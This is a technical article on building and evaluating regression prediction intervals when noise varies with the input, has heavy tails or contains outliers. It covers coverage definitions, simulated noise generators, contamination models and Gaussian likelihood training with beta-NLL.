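# Prediction Intervals for Regression When Noise Varies with the Input, Has Heavy Tails or Contains Outliers

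## What a prediction interval promises, and three kinds of difficult noise

Regression is the statistical task of predicting a number, such as a house price or a drop in blood pressure, from known inputs. The standard model writes the number to predict, called the response, as

$$y = f(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs, $f(x)$ is the average response at those inputs, and the noise is whatever moves a single response away from that average. A plain regression model outputs an estimate of $f(x)$ and nothing else. Some models also report uncertainty. They output a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the values the response might take, or a prediction interval, a range that should contain one future response at a stated level such as 90%.

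In a simulated case, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10, $f(x) = 2x$, and the noise is normal (bell-shaped) with standard deviation 1. At $x = 3$ the response averages 6. For a normal predictive distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, as Pourkamali-Anaraki sets out in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025), so here it runs from 4.355 to 7.645. The allowed share of misses is the miscoverage level, $\alpha$, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Intervals are judged by their coverage (the share of future responses that land inside) and their width, which is 3.29 here. Width matters because an interval from minus a billion to plus a billion would cover almost every response without being useful.

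### Coverage on average and coverage at one input

Suppose the noise instead has standard deviation 1 for $x$ below 5 and 3 from 5 upwards. A forecaster who knows $f$ but uses one width for all inputs can reach 90% coverage overall with the interval $f(x) \pm 3.85$, which contains nearly every response in the quiet half and 80% in the noisy half. This overall figure is marginal coverage, the share of responses inside their intervals, averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the same share at a single input value, and here it is far from 90% in both halves. Intervals of $\pm 1.645$ in the quiet half and $\pm 4.935$ in the noisy half would cover 90% at each input, with an average width of 6.58 against 7.70 for the constant-width intervals. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a study of calibration in high-energy physics, finds on synthetic data that constant-width intervals reach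 their marginal target but are too wide where the noise is low and too narrow where it is high.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, write the two promises as

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

with $C(x)$ the interval issued at input $x$. Their example is a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a drug. Marginal coverage allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that the ranges for older patients are right often enough to make up for it. Patients would obviously prefer the conditional promise.

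If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous input, because the distribution might change abruptly at exactly the $x$ in question and finite data cannot rule that out. Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Giving everyone 99.5% intervals meets it trivially, and they proved that no method does essentially better. Exact conditional coverage therefore requires an assumption about the distribution, for instance that it changes smoothly with $x$. The alternative is a weaker guarantee, such as coverage averaged over patients similar to the one being predicted. Split conformal prediction, which sets the interval width from held-out data, guarantees marginal coverage.

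Statisticians who evaluate whole predictive distributions make a related distinction between calibration and sharpness. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and sharp when its distributions are narrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrate the difference with simulated weather forecasters. Each day has a state $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 simulated days, the standard histogram check for calibration looked flat for both, as it should for calibrated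 forecasts.

The 90% interval is 3.29 wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. The climatological interval also covers about 98% of outcomes on days when $\mu = 0$ but only about 63% when $\mu = 2$, so a forecast can pass a calibration check and still have poor conditional coverage. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a narrow interval is useless if it misses too often.

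### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A prediction can miss because the response is noisy or because the estimate of $f$ is wrong. Suppose we estimate $f(3)$ in the simulated case by averaging 25 readings taken at $x = 3$, where the noise has standard deviation 1. The average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, so a 90% confidence interval for $f(3)$ itself is $\pm 0.33$. The prediction interval for the next reading must account for both sources of error, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 0.04} \approx 1.02$ and the interval is $\pm 1.68$. With 2,500 readings, the confidence interval shrinks to $\pm 0.03$, but the prediction interval narrows only to about $\pm 1.645$.

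It is easy to confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for $f(x)$. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, trained a neural network to output confidence intervals for $f(x)$ and found that prediction intervals from existing models were 13% to 148% wider. Neither kind is at fault, since a confidence interval is meant to cover $f(x)$ and a prediction interval is meant to cover a new outcome.

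Noise in the data is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the model's ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although the literature often says that only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. In the simulated case with noise of standard deviation 1, deleting $x$ from the records would turn the whole slope into noise and raise the standard deviation to about 5.9. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only within the chosen modelling framework. A theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric survives any amount of data of the kind the model will meet in use, yet disappears after a single observation of another kind. For example,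 another thousand readings from a thermometer with an unknown constant offset would not reveal the offset, but one comparison with a reference instrument would.

For someone issuing intervals, "noise" therefore means what remains unexplained given the recorded inputs and the chosen model.

### Three difficult conditions

The textbook case is normal noise with the same spread everywhere. Three departures from it cause most of the trouble.

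Heteroscedastic noise has a spread that depends on the input:

$$y = f(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The two-level example above has this form. A smoother version, with $\sigma(x) = 0.12 + 0.1|x|$, is one of the test problems for *TabICLv2* (2026), a network that predicts on new data tables without retraining. For this problem, the ideal 90% interval is 0.39 wide at $x = 0$ and 1.38 wide at $x = 3$.

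Heavy-tailed noise produces large errors whose frequency falls off as a power of their size:

$$\mathbb{P}(|\text{noise}| > t) \approx c\,t^{-1/\xi} \quad \text{for large } t.$$

The tail index $\xi$ measures how heavy the tail is. The usual example is the Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, for which $\xi = 1/\nu$. *Moments of Student's t-distribution* (Kirkby, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2019) gives its density as proportional to $(1 + t^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$. With $\nu = 3$, doubling the size of an already large error makes it about 8 times rarer. Under the normal distribution, errors beyond 4 standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than errors beyond 2, and errors beyond 8 are billions of times rarer than errors beyond 4.

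Heavy tails also make some familiar summary statistics infinite or undefined. For a Student-t variable $t$ with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the moment of order $k$, which is the average of $|t|^k$, is finite only when $k < \nu$, because its integrand behaves like $t^{k-\nu-1}$ for large $t$. *Central subspace data depth* (2026) proves that this condition is exact, including for fractional orders. A Student-t with $\nu = 2$ therefore has a mean but no finite variance.

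| Noise | $\xi$ | Mean | Variance | Fourth moment | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, $\nu=1$ | 1 | undefined | none | infinite | ±6.31 | ±63.7 |
| Student-t, $\nu=2$ | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | infinite | ±2.92 | ±9.92 |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 0.33 | 0 | 3 | infinite | ±2.35 | ±5.84 |
| Student-t, $\nu=5$ | 0.2 | 0 | 1.67 | 25 | ±2.02 | ±4.03 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | ±1.645 | ±2.58 |

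The interval columns are finite in every row because quantiles exist even where the variance does not. A method that uses the ranks of past errors can therefore still estimate them, while a method that uses a standard deviation may be trying to estimate something that does not exist. Heavy tails also widen the interval more at higher stated levels. Going from 90% to 99% widens the normal interval by a factor of 1.6 and the interval for $\nu = 2$ by a factor of 3.4.

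Contaminated data contain a share of observations that come from somewhere else. The standard description is the Huber model, after the statistician Peter Huber:

$$(1-\delta)\,P + \delta\,Q.$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution, $\delta$ is the contamination fraction, and $Q$ is the distribution of the outliers. $Q$ can be any distribution, including a very wide one or one that puts all its mass on a single value that a broken sensor keeps returning. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024), $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over input-response pairs, so an outlier can have an unusual input as well as an unusual response.

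### How one condition passes for another

The Student-t is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Drawing $\lambda$ from a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to $\nu/2$, then drawing a normal value with variance $1/\lambda$, gives exactly a Student-t with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. Kirkby and colleagues reproduce the short proof. The large errors come from occasional small values of $\lambda$, which make the variance large.

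Heteroscedastic noise can also look heavy-tailed when the analyst ignores $x$ and pools the residuals (responses minus predictions) over all inputs. In the two-level example, half the residuals have variance 1 and half have variance 9, so the pooled variance is 5 and the average fourth power is $\tfrac12(3 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 81) = 123$. The kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance and a common measure of tail weight, is $123/25 = 4.92$. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3, and a Student-t with $\nu = 7$ has 5. Among 1,000 residuals, the expected number beyond four standard deviations is 1.4 for the pooled normals and 2.1 for the Student-t, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. They differ clearly only at eight standard deviations, where the expected rate is about one residual in 800 million for the pooled normals and one in 33,000 for the Student-t.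 Few datasets are large enough to show this.

Real errors show the same thing. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, fitted tail shapes to nine sets of errors from machine-learning models of physical and chemical properties. The fitted degrees of freedom ranged from 0.8 to 10. Pernot then repeated the fit on z-scores (each error divided by the standard deviation the model predicted for it), and the tails got lighter for seven of the nine sets. For a random forest predicting diffusion data, the degrees of freedom rose from 2.2 to 7.9, which suggests that much of the apparent heaviness was varying spread that the model had already captured. For a Gaussian process on diffusion data, they stayed at 2.7, so either the noise is heavy-tailed at fixed $x$ or the model missed the variation in spread. The z-scores alone are not enough to tell which.

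Heavy tails and outliers are even harder to tell apart. Suppose 200 residuals come from a Student-t with $\nu = 3$, shrunk by a factor of 0.7 so that its 90% interval matches that of a standard normal. On average, two of them fall beyond $\pm 4.1$ and thirteen beyond $\pm 2$. If the residuals instead come from a standard normal with 1% of the values replaced by gross errors, all beyond $\pm 4.1$, the averages are two and eleven. The count beyond $\pm 2$ varies by about three from one sample to the next by chance alone, which is more than the difference between the two cases.

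Researchers also use the labels interchangeably. One test problem for *TabICLv2* is called "heavy-tailed noise", but its noise is a mixture of two normals, with 90% of the draws having standard deviation 0.2 and 10% having 0.8. Every moment of that mixture is finite, so it has no heavy tail by the power-law definition. Clarkson and colleagues' regression example of contamination uses a formula of the same form.

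### Every response, or only the clean ones?

The papers share a formula but have different goals. *TabICLv2* includes the problem to test extrapolation into the tails, so the wide 10% component is part of what the model should predict. Clarkson and colleagues treat that component as contamination and ask how often the interval contains a future clean response. With the numbers above, the 90% interval is $\pm 0.405$ for all responses and $\pm 0.33$ for clean ones. The narrower interval contains only 84% of all responses, and the wider one contains 96% of the clean ones, so each looks miscalibrated by the other's standard.

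A home insurer predicting next year's claims has to count all of them, including those that look like outliers. Most policies cost little in most years, but occasionally a house burns down and the insurer has to pay for it. By contrast, a chemist measuring a concentration with a sensor whose cable sometimes works loose wants to know where the true concentration will fall. Widening the range to include readings from a loose cable only makes the answer vaguer.

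The choice matters more at high coverage levels. For the same mixture, the interval must be $\pm 1.32$ to cover 99% of all responses and $\pm 0.52$ to cover 99% of the clean ones, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 1.2 at the 90% level. If one policy in a hundred has a large loss, a 90% interval can miss all of those losses and still reach its stated coverage. The insurer therefore needs a level well above 99%, where the two targets give very different widths.

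Clean coverage is also harder to check. In its simulations, *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) replaces training and calibration observations with corrupted ones at chosen rates. It leaves the test set clean, so the fraction of test responses inside the intervals estimates clean coverage. A laboratory has no clean test set unless it makes one, for example by repeating a few hundred measurements on an instrument it trusts.

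## Simulating the noise

A simulation can generate any number of clean test responses, whereas a laboratory that repeats measurements on a trusted instrument gets a few hundred. In a simulation, the researcher also knows the true average response at every input, the full distribution of the noise around it, and which points are corrupted, none of which an instrument can provide.

The usual check is to hold back part of the data and compute the fraction of responses that fall inside their intervals. This fraction estimates only marginal coverage. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) therefore recommends simulated data, which let us test coverage at each $x$ separately.

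When the noise distribution is known, conditional coverage can be computed without test responses, because the distribution function gives the probability that a response at $x$ falls inside a given interval. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) evaluates prediction sets this way over 50 repetitions. Known noise also provides a benchmark for width. In one test problem from *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019), the 90% intervals from an oracle that knows the distribution are 8.91 wide on average. Because the noise in that problem is normal, a method can produce narrower intervals on average only by covering less than 90% at some inputs.

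### One example in three versions

Pourkamali-Anaraki tests neural networks on a problem small enough to work out by hand. The input $x$ is a single number between 0 and 5, and the noise grows in proportion to it:

$$y = 2 + 3x + \sigma(x)\,e, \qquad \sigma(x) = 0.5x.$$

The original design has 1,000 training points with normal noise, and 10% of them receive extra noise. Dropping the outliers gives a simpler problem, and changing the distribution of $e$ gives a heavy-tailed one. With $x$ uniform on 0 to 5, the three versions are:

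- Version A: $e$ is standard normal.
- Version B: $e$ is a Student-t draw with 3 degrees of freedom, divided by $\sqrt{3}$ so that its variance is 1.
- Version C: $e$ is standard normal, and a random 10% of points get an additional, independent normal error with standard deviation $3\sigma(x)$.

At $x = 4$ the average response is 14 and $\sigma(x)$ is 2, so the ideal 90% interval in version A runs from 10.71 to 17.29. Since $\sigma(x)$ averages 1.25, an interval of $\pm q\,\sigma(x)$ has an average width of $2.5q$. In version C the two errors on a corrupted point have a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+9}\,\sigma(x) \approx 3.16\,\sigma(x)$.

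| Version | 90% interval, in units of $\sigma(x)$ | 99% interval, in units of $\sigma(x)$ | Average width at 90% | Draws beyond $5\sigma(x)$, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and the clean points of C | ±1.645 | ±2.58 | 4.11 | 0.0006 |
| B | ±1.36 | ±3.37 | 3.40 | 3.2 |
| C, all points | ±1.95 | ±5.20 | 4.87 | 11.4 |

Version C produces more large errors than B, but B produces more errors beyond $10\sigma(x)$. The expected counts per 1,000 draws beyond that threshold are 0.42 for B and 0.16 for C.

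In version A, the normal distribution function gives the exact conditional coverage at any $x$. Suppose a forecaster knows the line $2 + 3x$ but uses one width everywhere. The interval $2 + 3x \pm 2.43$ covers 90% of responses overall, but 99.9% at $x = 1.5$, 78% at $x = 4$ and 67% at $x = 5$. Pourkamali-Anaraki's test set has 100 points, of which about 20 would fall between $x = 4$ and $x = 5$. The share covered among 20 points has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a test set that small would give only a rough estimate of the undercoverage there.

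The noise in this design vanishes at $x = 0$, which happens with few real instruments. A method that divides errors by a predicted standard deviation will divide by numbers close to zero there.

### Matching one kind of noise to another

Versions A and B have equal variance, and yet the heavy-tailed version has the narrower 90% interval. The rare large draws use up much of the variance, which leaves the bulk of the distribution tighter. Half of the draws lie within $\pm 0.67$ in version A and within $\pm 0.44$ in version B. For version B the share of draws between $-u$ and $u$ has a closed form,

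$$\mathbb{P}(|e| \le u) = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan u + \frac{u}{1+u^2}\right),$$

and it equals the normal share at about $u = 2.1$, where both are 96.4%. Below that level the heavy-tailed noise needs the narrower interval, and above it the wider one. Someone who compared A and B only at 90% might conclude that heavy tails shrink intervals by 17%.

Matching by variance is still common. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) multiplies a Student-t draw with 5 degrees of freedom by $\sqrt{3/5}$ to give it unit variance. The alternative is to match a quantile. Multiplying a Student-t draw with 3 degrees of freedom by 0.70 gives it the same 90% interval as standard normal noise, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the shape of the distribution inside and outside that interval. The scaled noise has a variance of 1.47, compared with 1 for the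 normal, and its 99% interval is $\pm 4.08$, compared with $\pm 2.58$.

Student-t noise with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite variance, so only quantile matching works. A program will still return a standard deviation for each simulated sample, but it depends mostly on the largest draw and tends to grow with the sample size. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses unscaled Student-t noise with 2 degrees of freedom in one setting and standard normal noise in another. The 90% range of the Student-t noise is 1.8 times as wide, and the regression function also changes from linear to nonlinear. If a method does worse in the heavy-tailed setting, the cause may be the tails, the wider noise or the change in regression function.

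When noise is skewed, a study has to say which interval its methods are aiming for, because intervals with the same coverage can have different widths. If the noise is 0.3 times a log-normal draw (the exponential of a standard normal draw), an interval that leaves 5% on each side is 1.50 wide. One that starts at the lowest possible value and leaves the whole 10% on the upper side is 1.08 wide. Both cover exactly 90%. This noise also averages 0.49 rather than zero, so the average response lies 0.49 above the curve used in the simulation.

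Some generators control skewness with a parameter. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) adds rare positive jumps of about 5 to a small count variable, then flips the sign of the whole response with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0 all the jumps point upwards, and at 0.5 the distribution is symmetric. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) makes the shape of the noise depend on the input. The noise always has mean zero, but it is heavy-tailed when the first input is near 0 and right-skewed when it is near 1. A method that estimates one noise shape and rescales it by $\sigma(x)$ would handle all three versions of the example above, apart from the outliers, but would be wrong for noise whose shape changes with the input.

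### Outliers in the response, the input or both

Version C corrupts only the response, and only by adding symmetric noise around the true line. Such outliers widen the intervals but have little effect on the fitted line. An outlier in the input can move the line much more. Suppose we fit a straight line by least squares to 1,000 points from version A plus one point whose input was typed as 50 instead of 5, with its response correctly recorded as 17. That point lowers the fitted slope from 3 to about 1.5. If instead the input is right and the response is too high by 25, which is ten standard deviations at $x = 5$, the slope rises only to about 3.03.

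*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* covers several of these cases with four families of replacement points:

- a mean shift, which adds a constant to the response;
- variance inflation, which redraws the noise with a larger standard deviation;
- a heavy tail, which redraws the noise from the distribution in version B, times a constant;
- a shift of the inputs combined with noise that depends on them.

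In the last family, the corrupted observations have responses that still follow the true function, but their inputs lie where there are no clean points. The largest shift moves inputs from between $-1$ and $1$ to between 7 and 9. The paper also uses a point mass, where every corrupted observation has the same extreme input and a response of $-80$.

Each family has a severity sweep that increases the corruption in steps. For variance inflation, the multipliers are 3, 5, 10 and 15. They apply to the standard deviation, so a multiplier of 3 means nine times the variance. Version C, at 3.16, is close to the mildest step. The heavy-tail sweep starts at 1, which is misleading for the same reason as before. Noise with unit variance and 3 degrees of freedom puts only 6.5% of draws beyond $\pm 1.645$, compared with 10% for the clean normal noise, so replacing clean points with heavy-tailed ones makes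 errors of that size slightly rarer. The larger steps, 3, 5 and 10, do produce outliers in the usual sense.

### Which data to corrupt, and how many points

A simulator can corrupt the training data, which changes the fitted model; the calibration set (the held-out data that fix interval widths), which changes those widths; or the test data, which changes what the coverage figure measures. In version C, for example, an interval of $\pm 1.95\sigma(x)$ covers 90% of all responses and 95% of the clean ones, while $\pm 1.645\sigma(x)$ covers 85% of all responses and 90% of the clean ones.

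A paper should say whether its test set contains outliers. Pourkamali-Anaraki generates test points by "the same data generation process" as the training set. If that process includes the outlier step, the reported coverage counts the corrupted responses, so an interval that covers 90% of clean responses would cover less than 90% of the test set.

A simulation can corrupt a fixed or a random number of points. The Huber model corrupts each point independently with probability $\delta$, so with 1,000 points and $\delta = 0.1$ the count varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 9.5. In one repetition of an experiment in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, with 5,000 calibration points and $\delta = 0.1$, the four families replaced 537, 463, 452 and 491 points. The contamination rate therefore ranged from 9.0% to 10.7%, which explains some of the difference between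 families in a single run. Fixing the count removes this source of variation, but it also removes a risk that real users face, because they don't know how many of their points are corrupted.

To make the random version less noisy, the simulator draws one uniform random number per observation, keeps it for every $\delta$, and corrupts the observation if the number is at most $\delta$. When $\delta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the points already corrupted stay corrupted and about 1% of all observations are added. Differences along the sweep then reflect the added contamination and not a new random choice of points to corrupt. The paper also uses the same underlying noise draws at every severity.

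### Two published sets of generators

Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, study what happens with 100 to 1,000 observations, few enough that the choice of noise matters a great deal. Their underlying curve is $f(x) = x \sin x$, summed over the inputs when there are several. A single input is uniform on 0 to 10, and with 2, 5 or 8 inputs each is standard normal. They use a noise level $c = 0.3$ in three generators:

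$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}\quad & y = f(x) + c\,\varepsilon_1,\\
\text{scaled:}\quad & y = f(x) + c\,\varepsilon_1 + c\,|y|\,\varepsilon_2,\\
\text{skewed:}\quad & y = f(x) + c\,\eta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent standard normal draws and $\eta$ is log-normal. The scaled formula has $y$ on both sides, but $|y|$ most naturally means the size of the noise-free response, $|f(x)|$. If so, the noise has standard deviation $0.3\sqrt{1 + f(x)^2}$. With one input, this is 0.3 wherever the curve crosses zero and reaches 2.4 near $x = 8$, where $f$ peaks at 7.9. The noise level therefore rises and falls several times between 0 and 10, while in version A it only rises. The task is harder with eight inputs because the noise level depends on a sum over all of them, and a model can hardly find that level without first learning the curve.

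Kato and colleagues add a fourth generator for a single input, which they take from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019):

$$y = \text{Pois}(\sin^2 x + 0.1) + 0.03\,x\,\varepsilon_1 + 25 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{U < 0.01\}\,\varepsilon_2.$$

The first term is a random count averaging between 0.1 and 1.1, the second is noise that grows with $x$, and the third adds an error with standard deviation 25 to about one point in a hundred. These outliers are far larger than the other terms, but each of the smallest datasets, with 100 points, has a 37% chance of containing none.

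Ye and colleagues, who trained a network to output confidence intervals for $f(x)$, built two kinds of synthetic benchmark. In the standard one, the function, the noise, the inputs and the sample size all vary together, so the average result may hide a weakness that only one ingredient exposes. The stress test changes one component at a time around a common reference setting. Five of the changes concern noise:

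| Setting | What changes |
|---|---|
| Near-zero noise | noise scale 0.0001 to 0.01 times the signal scale |
| High noise | noise scale 0.5 to 2 times the signal scale |
| Heavy tails | Student-t noise with 3 to 8 degrees of freedom |
| Heteroscedastic noise | noise scale varies with the inputs |
| One-sided outliers | 1% to 8% of points, shifted by 10 to 50 times the reference scale |

Other settings change the regression function, for example by making it jump between a few constant values, or convert some inputs to categories and delete 10% to 30% of the entries. In version A, the standard deviation is 1.44 for the overall noise and 4.33 for the line $2 + 3x$. Their ratio is one third, which lies between those of the near-zero and high-noise settings.

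Because the outliers are one-sided, it is important to decide in advance what the interval should cover. In the most extreme setting, 8% of points are shifted up by 50 units, which raises the average response by 4 units. An interval for the average of all recorded responses would have to move up too, but Ye and colleagues measure coverage against the function they generated.

Changing one feature of the noise at a time makes it easy to tell what caused a failure, but it misses failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Ye and colleagues' heavy-tailed setting otherwise stays close to the reference, while version B combines heavy tails with a noise level that depends on $x$. Testing every on-off combination of the five noise changes would take 32 settings, compared with 6 for the reference and each change alone. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a guide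 from medical statistics, lists full, partial and one-at-a-time variation as options and recommends choosing among them based on the study's aims. For prediction intervals, a partial design that pairs heteroscedastic noise with each of the other changes seems a good compromise, since real noise is often heteroscedastic.

### Simulated corruption on real data

Simulated inputs are usually independent and evenly spread, unlike real ones. Ye and colleagues keep the inputs of 13 real datasets but replace the recorded outcomes with responses simulated from a known function with known noise. Coverage can then be computed exactly on real inputs, but the noise is artificial.

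*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* uses four real datasets, including California house prices and the ages of abalone. It keeps the recorded responses and corrupts part of the calibration set. Because the true function is unknown, the paper uses a neural network fitted to the unaltered training data in its place. The ideal interval is also unknown, so the paper compares its results with the interval that the same method gives without corruption. "Clean" therefore means only "as recorded", and the records may already contain outliers.

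The unit of severity also differs between the two settings. For simulated data it is the standard deviation of the noise. For real data it is the standard deviation of the absolute residuals, which is 0.60 times as large when the errors are normal. Variance inflation with a multiplier of 3 therefore makes the noise 3 times as wide as the clean noise in the simulation, but roughly 1.8 times as wide on a real dataset with normal errors.

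### How many repetitions

Each simulated dataset gives a slightly different coverage figure, so a study repeats the whole procedure and averages. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* advises picking the number of repetitions from the Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty that comes from stopping after finitely many runs. If each run checks a single new response, the standard error of a coverage near 90% is

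$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n_{\text{runs}}}}.$$

*Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) checks one new test point in each of 1,000 runs, so its coverage estimate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. A method that truly covers 90% could easily score 89% or 91%. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 3,600 runs. Scoring many test points per run takes much less computation, and Kato and colleagues use 10,000 in each of 100 runs. The remaining error comes from variation between runs. If coverage has a standard deviation of about one point across runs, the average over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.22 points. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, a template for planning such studies, gives formulas for other performance measures.

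Repeating a simulation averages over only the parts that each repetition redraws. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* generates one training set per setting, holds it fixed and redraws the calibration and test data 500 times. The average is a very precise estimate of how one fitted model performs, but that model may be unusually good by chance. Pourkamali-Anaraki trains each network 20 times to average over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights.

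Testing confidence intervals requires redrawing the training data. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, $y = ax + \text{noise}$. If the interval for the slope $a$ contains the true slope, the resulting interval for $f(x) = ax$ contains the true value at every $x$, and otherwise it misses the true value at every $x$ except zero. Even a method with exactly 95% coverage therefore has a measured coverage of either 100% or 0% on any one dataset, however many nonzero test inputs are used.

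### What simulated noise cannot show

Good results in simulation show only that a method copes with the kinds of noise that were simulated. Pourkamali-Anaraki's networks with normal and Student-t outputs stayed above 90% coverage throughout the synthetic experiment, but on a real dataset of concrete strengths none of the four methods tested reached 90% consistently. Such a gap could have many causes, including too little data for eight inputs and a regression function that the network cannot fit well, and the real data alone are not enough to identify the cause.

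The choice of generator can also favour a method. A network that outputs a Student-t distribution can match the noise in version B exactly, so its success there is weak evidence that it handles other heavy tails. Version C is a fairer test of this network, because no Student-t exactly matches a mixture of two normals. In all three versions the noise level changes linearly with the only input, which is one of the easiest patterns for a model to learn.

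The generators described above also draw their errors independently. Real errors often come in groups. For example, a badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading taken that week, and a storm damages many insured houses on the same day. An interval method could pass all of these tests and still miss many claims from the same storm. Simulating grouped errors requires a model of how they depend on each other, which someone has to estimate from real records or guess.

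## Fitting a model of the noise level and its shape

A network trained by least squares outputs one number per input, its estimate of the average response. To give an interval, it also needs a description of the noise. The usual approach, which dates from the 1990s, is to add a second output for the variance and assume that the noise is normally distributed.

### The Gaussian likelihood

Call the two outputs $m(x)$ and $s(x)$, for mean and variance. The model then gives a response $y$ at input $x$ the density

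$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s}\right).$$

Training looks for the weights that make the observed responses as probable as possible. The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product over points, so we take its negative logarithm to get a sum. Without the constant, each point contributes

$$\ell = \tfrac12 \log s + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s}.$$

The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises errors, but less so where the variance is large. If $s$ were fixed for all inputs, minimising this loss would be the same as least squares.

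For a fixed mean, the best variance follows from the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = \frac{s-(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Averaged over many responses at the same input, this is zero when $s$ equals the average squared error around $m$, which includes any error in the mean as well as the noise. In version A of the running example, the noise at $x = 4$ has variance 4, so a network whose mean is off by 1 there will fit a variance of 5. Its 90% interval is 12% wider than necessary but still covers 90.0% of responses, so a coverage check would not reveal the error in the mean.

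### Why badly fitted points lose weight

The gradient for the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{s}.$$

Each error is divided by the predicted variance. In version A, the noise variance is 0.25 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 4$, so an error at $x = 1$ counts 16 times as much as an equal error at $x = 4$. This weighting is what we want, because responses at $x = 1$ give more information about where the line runs.

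But the variance output also grows wherever the network has not yet learned the curve, because the errors there are large, and those points then have less influence on the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ and normal noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but its fit was still poor after 10 million with the Gaussian likelihood.

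The network first learns roughly the best straight line and sets its variance to match the remaining error. This state is stable for a while because errors above and below the line balance. Then the network starts to follow the curve in one region, and the variance there drops towards $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Where the fit is still flat, the average squared error is about $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$, so a point there has 800 times less weight than a point in the fitted region. Errors in the flat region are about 28 times larger, which only partly offsets the lower weight, so the typical gradient there is 28 times smaller. Training on squared error would have made it 28 times larger. Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as a change in how often training samples each point. By this measure, the probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

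Their repair, called $\beta$-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood), multiplies each point's loss by $s^\beta$. The training code treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients, so the factor only changes the size of the step:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_\beta}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{s^{1-\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_\beta}{\partial s} = \frac{s-(y-m)^2}{2s^{2-\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary likelihood, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues found to be generally the best compromise, the factor of 800 in the example shrinks to 28. The optimal mean and variance are the same for every $\beta$. The modified loss doesn't measure quality, so one should still monitor the original likelihood during training.

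No single $\beta$ suits every problem, because the right weight depends on why the errors are large. Discounting points with large errors is right when their responses are noisy, but it can be harmful when the points are merely hard to fit. In a dataset of a robot sliding objects, a model trained with the plain likelihood predicted high variance for a fraction of the points instead of fitting them well, and those were the most important points, where physical interactions took place.

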